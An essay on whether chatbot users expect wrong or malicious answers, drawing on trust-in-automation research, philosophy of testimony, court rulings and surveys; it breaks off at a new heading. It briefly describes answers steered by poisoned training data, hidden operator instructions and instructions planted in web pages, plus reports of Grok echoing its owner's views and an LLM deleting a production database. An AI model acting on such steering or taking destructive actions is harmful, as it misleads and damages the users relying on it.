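# Do users of AI chatbots expect wrong or malicious answers, and does it change the harm?

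## What does it mean to expect a wrong or malicious answer?

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs, trained on very large collections of writing, that reply to text with text. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of their answers are right, but some are false, and a false answer usually reads as smoothly as a true one. An answer may also be malicious, meaning that somebody has arranged for it to work against the user. How much harm bad answers do depends partly on how much users trust them. Some people hold that the typical user takes an answer as correct, while others hold that users already discount what they read.

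Suppose three parents each ask a chatbot how much fever syrup to give their child. They all get the same reply, which names a brand and a number of milliliters. Pharmacies sell the syrup in two strengths, and the number is right for only one of them. Ruth assumes the answer is right and measures out that amount. Karim has seen chatbots make mistakes and thinks this could easily be another, so he reads the label on the bottle. Joan wonders whether someone paid for the reply to mention that brand. She opens a cheaper syrup with the same ingredient, but measures out the amount in the reply without checking it.

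Before judging the answer, each parent has an *expectation*, an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong or to work against them. Joan is the most suspicious of the three, but she may still give the wrong dose because she suspected a sales pitch and never considered a mistake.

### Opinion, judgment and action

In ordinary talk, "trust" can mean a general opinion of chatbots, a judgment of one particular answer, or what a person does with that answer. These can easily differ. Karim may think poorly of chatbots and still pour the dose one suggests at three in the morning, with the label in tiny print. Ruth, who thinks well of them, may reject the same dose because she remembers a smaller one from the last fever.

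Researchers who study how people work with machines met the same confusion long before chatbots. In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. They used a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior. In this model, an expectation is a belief, *trust* is an attitude, and *reliance* is a behavior. Researchers measure trust by what people report. Reliance means adopting an answer or acting on it, whatever the person says about trust.

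Whether people rely on a machine depends on more than trust. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. The opposite case matters more for chatbots, where a user may doubt an answer but rely on it anyway because *verification* (checking it against another source, a test or their own work) seems more trouble than it is worth.

General and particular trust are also only loosely linked. Lee and See cite work on relationships between people that found no reliable connection between the two. They also describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who gave people a questionnaire on complacency toward automation and then had them monitor an automated system. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores caught 18.7%. This is a single surprising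 result, but it is a good reason not to infer how people will behave from their questionnaire answers.

Reliance can go wrong in two ways, depending on whether the answer deserved it.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Ruth overrelies on the number if her bottle is the other strength. If the number were right for her bottle, but she rejected the number and gave the child nothing, that would be *underreliance*, which can also do harm.

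### Wrong answers and malicious ones

The syrup answer is an example of *wrong output*, an answer that is false or faulty though no one intended it to be. Wrong output includes hallucinations, which *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) defines as outputs that are factually incorrect yet appear plausible.

*Malicious output* works against the user because something steers it that way. The steering can come from the model's training. A developer may have trained the model to favor certain answers, an outsider may have slipped doctored text into the training data, or training may have left the model inclined to pursue goals that conflict with the user's. The steering can also come from the operator, the company that builds a product on the model and writes standing instructions that users never see. A pharmacy chain, for example, could instruct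 its chatbot to recommend the house brand. Finally, a third party can plant text where the model will read it, such as instructions hidden in a web page the chatbot consults.

Philosophers made much the same distinction about human informants. In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume asked whether a man who reports a wonder might "deceive or be deceived". Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) write in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a reliable informant must be competent enough to have true information and benevolent enough to want to share it. Wrong output is a failure of competence, and malicious output is a failure of benevolence. But Sperber and colleagues also count indifference to the truth as a lack of benevolence, so someone who thinks that LLMs produce plausible text without regard to truth could count hallucinations as failures of benevolence too. It is more useful to treat hallucinations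 as mistakes, since nobody is targeting anyone with them.

The same sentence about milliliters could be a mistake or put there on purpose, and the user can't tell which by reading it. But the checks that catch mistakes may not catch malice. Joan's brand may be a good syrup at twice the price, so that every fact in the answer survives a check and the harm lies in what the answer left out. The table above has no good place for that case. Asking the same chatbot again may produce a different number if the first was a mistake, but it does little against steering that acts on every reply. Mistakes also occur wherever the model is weak, whereas a person who steers answers can pick the subjects that users are least able to check. A user could therefore be well prepared for mistakes but not for malice, or the other way round.

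### Why acceptance may be the default

Ruth read the answer and believed it without deciding to. There is a long-running debate over whether people normally believe what others tell them in this way.

In *The Philosophy of Reid*, a later edition of work from 1764, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that nature gives people matching tendencies to speak the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and to believe what they hear, the principle of credulity. Even the greatest liars, he wrote, speak truth a hundred times for each lie. His main argument was that if belief in testimony came from reasoning and experience, it would grow with them, and small children would be the hardest people to convince. But children, he observed, believe everything they are told until they are deceived, and experience then restrains a trust they had from the beginning.

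Hume had taken the opposite view. He argued that people believe witnesses only because they have found by experience that reports usually match the facts. Most speakers have decent memories, some inclination to truth, and a sense of shame when caught in a falsehood, and without these qualities people would not trust their word. He therefore thought witnesses deserve suspicion when they contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. Both philosophers expect bad experiences to lower trust, but they disagree about whether a newcomer trusts from the start. On Reid's account, a first-time chatbot user begins by believing what it says, whereas on Hume's, the user has no experience of chatbots to go by and would presumably rely on experience with whatever the chatbot most resembles, such as a search engine or a knowledgeable friend.

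Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that listeners make sense of a remark by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. The maxims that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* quotes from his work include "Try to make your contribution one that is true" and "Be relevant". In one of his examples, someone mentions being low on gas and is told that there is a station around the corner. The listener assumes that the station is open, though the speaker never said so. Similarly, the reply gave the parents with the syrup a number, and they assumed that it applied to the bottle in their hands.

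In *Truth Default Theory*, Timothy Levine argues that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then they do not even think of doubting. The triggers he lists include an apparent motive to lie, a manner that seems dishonest, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts, and a warning from someone else. The evidence comes largely from experiments in which people judge whether statements are true or lies. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that people average 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%. They believe more often than they doubt, even when the experimenter has warned them that some speakers may be lying.

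Levine regards this as sensible because overall accuracy is an average of accuracy on honest messages and accuracy on lies, weighted by how common each is. Suppose a trusting listener is right about 80% of honest messages and 30% of lies, and a wary one is right about 50% and 60%. In a laboratory where half the messages are lies, both score 55%. Where 95% of messages are honest, the trusting listener scores 77.5% and the wary one 50.5%, though the trusting listener still misses most of the lies. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares the theory with a rival in which people weigh whatever information they have in a roughly Bayesian way. The two accounts agree on many predictions about behavior, so whether a special default state exists matters less here than the behavior both describe.

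Sperber and colleagues object to the idea of a default more directly. They argue that humans have mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which guard against misinformation all the time, mostly at a low level. The best-known evidence for automatic belief came from Daniel Gilbert's laboratory, where people read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then learned whether each was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. But it makes no difference to anyone if a statement about Monishnas is false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the design with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Another worry is logical, since people who examine a claim only when circumstances call for it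 must already be watching for those circumstances.

They compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people can trust one another not to collide because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, though it is the opposite of blind trust. I find Ruth's behavior consistent with this.

Ruth could be watching in this way, because her child's dose matters a great deal to her. But vigilance toward what an answer says works by comparing it with what one already believes, and a parent who doesn't know what a normal dose is can't make that comparison.

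### What autopilots taught

People also carry habits over from machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used the word *misuse* for overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system or can bias their decisions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information, and to follow it even against other evidence. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The opposite failure is *disuse*, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) likewise starts from the finding that people often rely on automation too much and often too little.

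Lee and See argue that designers should aim for *calibration*, which is trust that matches what the system can do. They refine this idea with *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust separates more capable from less capable performance, and *specificity*, which is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

Knowing a chatbot's error rate helps users only if they can tell which answers to doubt, or if the knowledge prompts them to check. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a user believes that it is right 90% of the time. This user is perfectly calibrated overall. But if they accept every answer, they adopt all ten wrong ones. If they reject ten answers at random, they can expect to catch one wrong answer and throw away nine right ones.

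Ryser and colleagues applied Lee and See's model to chatbots in an online survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany or Switzerland. About 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70 to 80% when it had to be correct. Higher stakes do not themselves make an answer less likely to be true. Perhaps this person's important questions are also harder, but more likely the person expected the same accuracy and set a higher threshold for relying on the answer.

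Lee and See also distinguish three grounds for trusting a machine: *performance* (its record), *process* (how it works and whether that suits the task), and *purpose* (why its designers built it). Expecting a wrong answer is mostly a judgment about performance and process, while expecting a malicious one is a judgment about purpose. A good record is weak evidence about purpose if only a few answers are steered.

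### Where a chatbot fits

Using a chatbot is much like having a conversation, and Lee and See note that people respond to technology socially. A reasonable guess is that people's habit of believing each other carries over to chatbots. But Levine's theory is about people judging people, and only experiments that count how often users adopt wrong answers can settle whether the habit carries over.

The reasons those habits make sense among humans apply less well to chatbots. Sperber and colleagues observe that other people are, in general, mistaken no more often than we are, since "we" and "they" are the same people. This does not hold for a chatbot, which may know far more than the user about one question and be badly wrong about the next. Hume's witness risks shame if caught in a falsehood, but a chatbot has no reputation to lose in the conversation, and the company, which does have one, takes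 no part in it. Many of the usual triggers for suspicion are also missing. Replies seldom sound hesitant, and if an operator is paid to recommend a syrup, the user cannot see the operator's face or circumstances to detect the motive.

The comparison with an autopilot fails for a different reason. An autopilot does a narrow job, and when a ship runs aground, it is obvious that something failed. A chatbot takes questions on almost anything, so good answers about recipes are weak evidence that its answers about doses will be right. Users often never learn whether an answer was right. If the child's fever comes down by morning, Ruth will probably count the answer as good, whichever bottle she had.

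## Who says users already discount the answers, and who says they do not?

People who say that users already discount the answers can conclude that mistakes do little harm and that checking is the user's job. Their critics think most users take a fluent answer as fact. One could also argue that users differ too much for either claim to be useful, or that their expectations hardly matter because they behave the same way regardless.

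### The Galactica dispute

In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Meta hoped it would speed up routine research, but scientists attacked it for producing convincing falsehoods, and Meta took the demo down after two days. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that Galactica gave Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, citations to papers that did not exist. It also reports that Galactica wrote an encyclopedia article about the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who judged 85% of the information in it to be wrong, though plausibly phrased.

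Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product. He wrote that it was convenient, like a driving assistant in a car, but did not replace scientific work or thinking. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that when the demo went offline, he complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it".

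This defense does not need Galactica to be accurate, but it does need researchers to check its output. A scientist who knows that the model invents citations can look each one up and lose only a few minutes to the invented ones. LeCun's comparison with driving slightly weakens his defense, though, because one would expect drivers to rely too much on a car that mostly steers itself, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse.

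Black was also worried about people who never use the tool. He wrote that its text "will slip into real scientific submissions", where it would be hard to detect, and that later papers would copy the false citations. He thought a notice about hallucinations would not be enough. Only people using the demo see such a notice. Even if nearly every author checked the output, the few who did not could pass invented results to readers who had no reason to suspect a machine wrote them.

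LeCun later argued that the critics' fears had not come true. Naik (2024), in *Who killed Galactica*, quotes him as saying that LLMs had not hurt the scientific publication system, "let alone destroyed" it, and had if anything helped. If he is right, that counts against Marcus's warning of a tipping point in the flow of misinformation. It counts less against Black, because errors that are hard to detect would do little visible damage.

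Developers' terms also make users responsible for checking answers. *The case Walters v OpenAI* (2023) points out that OpenAI's terms of use made it the user's responsibility to "evaluate the accuracy of any Output". Such terms are not evidence that users check the answers, or even that they have read the terms. The clause also covers only accuracy, so users would not learn from it that somebody might steer an answer.

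### "ChatGPT will lie to you"

Willison (2023), a programmer, argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that new users wrongly expect an all-knowing computer that cannot lie. Decades of science fiction have taught them to think of AI this way, and ChatGPT seems to fit at first because it is capable and writes well. Users learn otherwise as they spend more time with it and watch it fail at arithmetic or invent the contents of a web page from only its address. Until then they are easy to mislead, and in April 2023 Willison considered this the most direct harm that LLMs were doing.

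Some readers objected to the word "lie" because a model has no intentions. Willison agreed that LLMs are "fancy matrix arithmetic", but he thought a blunt warning would help people more than a discussion of whether "hallucinate" or "confabulate" is the better verb. However, "lie" implies malice, and he was warning about mistakes. Someone who took the warning literally might look for a motive, as Joan did, and miss the mistake.

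Willison did not want people to give up ChatGPT. He used LLMs every day for programming and felt it would be unethical not to help others do the same. He also did not think the existing warnings had settled the matter. At the end of May, he drew attention to an article in which the journalist James Vincent called OpenAI's warnings ineffective (Willison, 2023).

If the illusion fades with use, the problem should shrink as newcomers gain experience. But Tedone (2026), a lawyer, argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that as AI becomes more popular and more trusted, users will be more likely to regard its answers as accurate and less likely to check them, whatever the disclaimers. Both views could be right for their own time. In early 2023, a regular user could hardly miss ChatGPT's mistakes in arithmetic. As models improve, regular users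 see fewer obvious mistakes and may conclude that the answers are fine.

### The fallible colleague

Some people who use LLMs heavily for research treat an answer like a remark from a somewhat less reliable colleague. They reason that nobody checks everything a colleague says, and that a remark that is probably true is still evidence. They think users should save their checking for subjects where LLMs are especially likely to make things up. They also think users can trust the outline of an answer more than its details, because a model may invent a detail of bankruptcy law but will rarely invent a whole account of how bankruptcy works. The situation reminds them of the early days of Wikipedia, when skeptics kept insisting that it was not a real source.

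Critics reply that a colleague asked about an unfamiliar subject, such as crop rotation or seventeenth-century Spain, will usually admit to not knowing, unless they have some reason to look clever. An LLM will more often produce something vague or false that reads like an answer. Critics also say that users can't simply watch out for certain risky subjects, because in every field the questions a model gets wrong are close to the ones it gets right, and a non-expert can't tell which are which. Asking a second LLM helps little if it has the same weaknesses. Some people who learned a subject from an LLM found, on reading further, that even the broad outline had misled them.

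The colleague argument is right that evidence can be useful without being certain, and verifying every sentence about how to set up a microphone would be silly. But a colleague can say "I don't know", and the argument offers no substitute for that. Resolution, in Lee and See's sense, depends on such signs. Staddon and Oprea look for them in *Better LLM Alignment by Empowering Humans to Safely Interact with LLMs*. They cite a small study of computer-security questions in which GPT-4, now an old model, gave more faulty answers when its reply began by talking around the question. They add that existing techniques for detecting hallucinations are not meant for non-experts.

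Colleagues also generally mean well, so a user who trusts a chatbot as they would a colleague allows for honest mistakes but not for deliberately slanted answers. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, points out that a developer can control what its LLM writes, and therefore what everyone who uses it reads. Earlier in 2025, when people asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok for its view on Israel and Palestine, it searched the internet for Musk's position and repeated it. Grok's developers said this was unintended and that they had fixed it, but somebody could do the same thing on purpose.

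### Different users, and users who know better

What is true of Willison's newcomer may be false of LeCun's scientist or the researcher who treats an LLM as a colleague, which is a reason to distrust any claim about the typical user. Suppose that 90 of 100 users check every answer and the other 10 check nothing. The average user is very careful, but 10 people adopt every wrong answer they receive. If those 10 are also the ones asking about medicine, the average is misleading about harm. The same person may also be careful one day and careless the next.

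Even users who expect mistakes may not act accordingly. Carlini describes a programmer who has an LLM do a job, does not check the output, and accidentally connects the chatbot to the company's production database. The chatbot then deletes the database. Programmers are unlikely to believe that computers are all-knowing. The Decoder made a related point about Galactica in 2022, writing that the danger was people adopting its results without question, perhaps for convenience.

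People can doubt an LLM's answers and still reasonably leave some of them unchecked. Those who treat an LLM as a colleague say they don't verify most of what they read, which is sensible for a camera setting. Their behavior contradicts their stated doubts only if they also skip the check when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### What courts think a reasonable user expects

Some lawsuits turn on whether a sensible person would have believed a chatbot, so courts have had to take a view.

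In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the reply, passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt phoned the airline the same day to ask the size of the discount, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned the rule. Moffatt flew at full price and asked for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

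Rivers (2024), deciding *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages over wrong information from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada had argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another. The chatbot may not have been an LLM, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out.

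The court in the Georgia case *Walters v. OpenAI* reached the opposite conclusion. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law required him to show that a reader could reasonably take the words as "describing actual facts" about him.

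Riehl was an unusually well-prepared reader. He knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he knew that ChatGPT's accusation against Walters was false. In May 2025 Judge Cason decided the case for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her conclusion that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". Walters would have lost anyway, because he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

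Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports a brief in which Walters answered the disclaimers by comparing OpenAI to the neighborhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison is good because people do believe gossip and may remember the story after forgetting the caveat. Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew that the model would hallucinate. The judge replied that such a rule would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

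The two cases had different but compatible outcomes. Moffatt asked an airline about its own rules, which most customers would expect it to know, and lost money by believing the reply. Riehl asked a general-purpose chatbot about a document it could not open, and he did not believe the reply for long. Judge Cason was considering a reader in Riehl's position, so her ruling is a poor guide to people who have never caught ChatGPT inventing things. She also assumed that a reader who knows about hallucinations would check an answer before believing it. Tedone thinks courts may find that assumption harder to sustain as people come to rely on AI in everyday work.

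Two German courts described users of AI search summaries differently within four days of each other in 2026. In LG München I (2026), the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop displaying false claims that tied two publishers to scams. The disputed summary opened with "Yes", listed signs of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. The judges concluded that the summary was Google's own statement and more than a display of search results. Some of its claims did not appear on any of the pages it linked to, so a user who followed the links could have grown suspicious.

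Google argued in a German court that users generally understand that AI answers may contain inaccuracies, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court would not make users responsible for fact-checking. ASIS International adds that a disclaimer advising users to verify the information did not protect Google, which announced that it would appeal.

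The Berlin court, hearing trademark and unfair-competition claims, declined to treat such summaries as the search company's own commercial communication. It held that users understand them as summaries of what other websites contain, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). How users understand a summary could affect their trust in it as well as the company's liability. Someone who takes it as Google's own statement may trust it as much as they trust Google, even when the pages behind it are poor.

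Google also relied on users' knowledge of AI errors when the activist Robert Starbuck sued it in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI products. It did not contend that the statements were true. Its motion to dismiss, quoted in Mind Matters (2025), invoked "a reasonable reader" and "the well-known evidence of LLM hallucination". In July 2026 Judge Adams let the case proceed (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Without evidence, the judge wrote, the court could not determine "what disclaimer was presented to whom", and *Walters* was no help because the Georgia court had a full record about one particular reader. Of these rulings, this one comes closest to holding that courts should not ask about the typical user. According to Starbuck's complaint, one reader asked him whether an accusation was true, while another seemed to believe that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol.

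Starbuck also alleges that Google maliciously engineered its AI to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. His evidence includes an "admission" by the AI, which was also his source for the figure of 2,843,917 users who had received falsehoods about him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to rely on a system that he says routinely makes things up. Judge Adams let both allegations stand for now, because at this stage a claim need only be possible. He also observed that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer about accuracy bears on deliberate falsehood.

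No court in these cases found that a reader had acted on a false answer about somebody else. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a complaint in which a Minnesota company alleges that customers did so, canceling contracts after a Google tool falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. If the company can prove this, those customers acted on the answer despite well-known evidence of hallucination.

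### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- How likely do users think it is that an answer is wrong? LeCun's defense requires them to expect errors, and Willison thought that newcomers did not.
- Does experience make people more doubtful, as Willison observed, or more trusting, as Tedone expects?
- How much do users differ, and do the most trusting ones ask the questions where a mistake does the most damage?
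- Do people who expect errors check more? Judge Cason assumed that a reasonable user would, but Carlini's programmer did not.
- When people do not check, can they still tell which answers to doubt? Treating an LLM like a colleague is safe only if they can.
- Do disclaimers change what users do, or only who has to pay?
- How many wrong answers reach people who never used the chatbot, as Black feared?
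- Do users consider that someone may have steered an answer, and does the suspicion help them when someone has?

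## What do users say they expect, and how do they differ?

Asking users is the obvious way to find out whether they discount a chatbot's answers. Pollsters have asked people about artificial intelligence (AI) for years, but they usually ask whether people trust it and rarely ask how often people think it is wrong.

The American polling company Verasight came close to measuring what users expect when it asked 1,000 US adults how much of the time they thought they could "trust artificial intelligence (AI) to provide correct information". *How people are using AI while trust lags* (2026) reports that 12% answered none of the time, 51% some of the time, 29% most of the time, and 9% always or just about always. Verasight published these figures in May 2026 but collected them in April 2025, when people were using much weaker models.

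About 62% of these adults seem to doubt AI's answers, since someone who takes the answers as correct would hardly pick "some of the time". But 38% of the sample used no chatbots, and the published percentages don't separate them from users. Even if every non-user was a doubter, doubters who did use chatbots would still make up 24% of the sample. Users made up 62% of the sample, so at least about 39% of them expected AI to be right only some of the time or never. The true share is probably higher, because some non-users must have thought well of AI.

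That makes it unlikely that nearly everyone believes a fluent answer. But it is weak evidence of how many mistakes people expect. A user who thinks AI gets three answers in ten right would choose "some of the time", and so might one who finds it reliable for recipes but very unreliable for law.

Answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. A year earlier, Verasight had asked people whether they agreed that "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". *Nearly half don't trust new AI tools like ChatGPT* reports that 48% disagreed and 24% agreed. The difference between the two polls probably reflects the change in wording more than a change in public opinion. Distrust appears to have risen from 48% to 62% if people who answered "some of the time" in the later poll are counted as distrustful, but to have fallen to 12% if they are not.

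### Doubters who stay away

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot, and 49% said yes. It then asked the 2,502 non-users how much each of five possible reasons applied to them. "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason for 45% of non-users and a minor reason for another 30% (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Since non-users are about half the population, roughly 38% of American adults avoid chatbots at least partly because they expect wrong answers.

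Polls of the general public can therefore make users look more doubtful than they are. Suppose that half of 100 adults expect frequent mistakes, and that 20 of these doubters use chatbots, compared with 40 of the other 50 adults. A poll of all 100 would find that 50% are doubters, but only a third of the 60 users are. This is an example of *selection*, in which users differ from non-users because their expectations helped decide which group they joined. Because doubters use chatbots less, the people best prepared for a wrong answer are also less likely to receive one.

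Distrust surely keeps some people from using chatbots, but Pew's 75% probably overstates this selection. Respondents could endorse all five reasons, and a person with no use for a chatbot may still agree that it might be inaccurate. More of them named a lack of interest (60%) or worries about personal information (54%) as a major reason. A global survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG got a much lower figure for distrust among employees who never use AI at work. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 12% of these employees said they did not trust AI tools, while 58% said the tools were not helpful, required or used for their work. In the United States and several other rich countries, 15 to 20% said they did not trust them.

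Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT*, an older American survey, found that most Americans lacked trust in ChatGPT's ability to provide accurate information, compared with only three in ten ChatGPT account holders. People who already trusted ChatGPT may have been more likely to open accounts, or good experiences with it may have increased account holders' trust.

Pew has not published any question from its 2026 survey about how accurate users think chatbots are, though it held some questions back. The published results suggest that users believe much of what they read. Among users, 58% said chatbots help how informed they are, while 10% said chatbots hurt it, and people probably wouldn't feel informed by answers they didn't believe. Also, 42% of users had turned to a chatbot for medical advice, where a wrong answer can be dangerous.

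*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about one in five non-users thought it at least somewhat likely that they would use a chatbot within a year. Non-users are more doubtful than users, so if more of them do start, users will become more doubtful on average, even if nobody changes their mind.

Search engines show AI summaries at the top of results to anyone who searches, so people have less choice about seeing them, and selection should matter less. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025, and 65% said they came across these summaries at least sometimes. Among people who had seen them, 53% had at least some trust in the information, including 6% who trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or no trust in it (*Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*).

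These answers give some support to Google's argument in Germany that users generally understand that AI answers may contain inaccuracies, since people can have "some" trust in summaries while knowing they can be wrong. In the same survey, 72% called the summaries at least somewhat useful, 19 points more than had at least some trust in them. So roughly a fifth or more of the people who had seen summaries found them useful but had little or no trust in them, and may well be using them anyway.

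### Trust in 47 countries

The largest survey is the Melbourne and KPMG one, which 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, answered online between November 2024 and January 2025. The main question was how willing people were to trust AI in general and three particular uses of it. On average across these four, 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling, and 19% were neither. For generative AI tools, which include chatbots, 44% were willing and 37% were unwilling.

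Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reported that more than half of people globally were "unwilling to trust AI", which is true only if that group includes people who said they were neither willing nor unwilling.

The share of people willing to trust AI averaged 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. It was 79% in Nigeria, 76% in India and 68% in China, but 42% in the United Kingdom, 41% in the United States, 32% in Germany, 28% in Japan and 25% in Finland.

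Some of this gap could come from who answers online surveys. In emerging economies, people who do so tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population, and 78% of the Nigerian respondents had a university degree. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but this adjustment can't show how people without internet access would have answered. People in some countries may also give more favorable ratings than people elsewhere who hold the same view.

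The survey's measure of trust also combines willingness to rely on an AI system's output with willingness to share information with it. A Finn who believed everything a chatbot told her but would never show it her medical records would therefore appear only partly trusting. In separate questions, 65% of respondents gave a favorable answer about AI's technical ability, including whether its output was accurate and reliable, and 52% did about whether it was safe, secure and ethical. Even in Finland, half the respondents thought AI systems provided a helpful service, twice as many as were willing to trust them.

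A country's distrust of AI is a poor measure of how many wrong answers its people expect, because much of that distrust is about privacy, safety and AI's effects on society.

The Melbourne team had asked similar questions in 17 of these countries in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By late 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems had fallen from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees using AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people became more careful after they encountered AI's limitations, including hallucinations. This fits Willison's view that people lose their illusions about ChatGPT by using it.

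But the comparison over time used questions about AI in healthcare, in human resources and in general, and left out generative AI, which the 2022 survey had not covered. Each survey also drew a fresh sample, so the comparison can't show whether any individual's trust fell. Within the latest survey, people who used AI more frequently tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

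These results are compatible. Trusting people may use AI more, while news stories about hallucinations make everyone a little warier. To learn how experience affects people's expectations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they started using a chatbot.

### What a question about trust cannot show

Two people who both think a chatbot is right 90% of the time may give a pollster opposite answers about whether they trust it, depending on what they would use it for. A man who uses it to plan dinners says he does, while a nurse who might use it to look up doses says she doesn't.

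A single figure for distrust in AI combines people who expect mistakes with people who suspect the company's motives. Pew found in 2026 that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but someone with that worry may still think the answers are accurate.

A trust figure also cannot show whether people trust AI too much. If 46% of people are willing to trust it, that might be too many or too few, depending on how often it answers their questions correctly.

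A better survey would show people some typical questions and ask how many out of ten answers they expected to be wrong. Researchers could then put the same questions to a chatbot and count the wrong answers. This would still not measure what people do with an answer they half believe. The best-known survey figures on that come from the workplace.

### What employees admit to

Two figures from the Melbourne and KPMG survey are cited especially often: 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% have made mistakes in their work because of AI. They seem to show that most people believe whatever AI tells them.

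The researchers surveyed only employees who use AI at work and asked how often they had done each thing. The totals include everyone who did not say "never".

| How often, at work | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating the information | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Made mistakes due to AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

In its summary, Melbourne Business School says many employees "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66%)", which makes an occasional lapse sound like a habit. The figure is the share of employees who have done this at least once, not the share of answers that go unevaluated. It includes both an employee who once pasted an AI-written birthday message into an email without reading it closely and one who does the same with every contract.

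On average, about half of the same employees also said that they critically engage with AI most of the time or always, which includes verifying its output before using it. Someone who usually checks but sometimes doesn't could truthfully give both answers.

The 56% probably misses many mistakes, because employees can report only the ones they noticed, and some would rather not admit to those. But it also includes mistakes not caused by a wrong answer, such as misreading a correct one. Of those who used AI at work, 73% used general-purpose tools like ChatGPT, but 45% used voice assistants like Siri, so some of the mistakes may not have involved a chatbot.

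The survey shows that employees commonly rely on AI output without checking it, and that many know this has caused them problems. It does not show that they expected the output to be right, since they may have skipped checking because they were in a hurry.

### What people think a chatbot does

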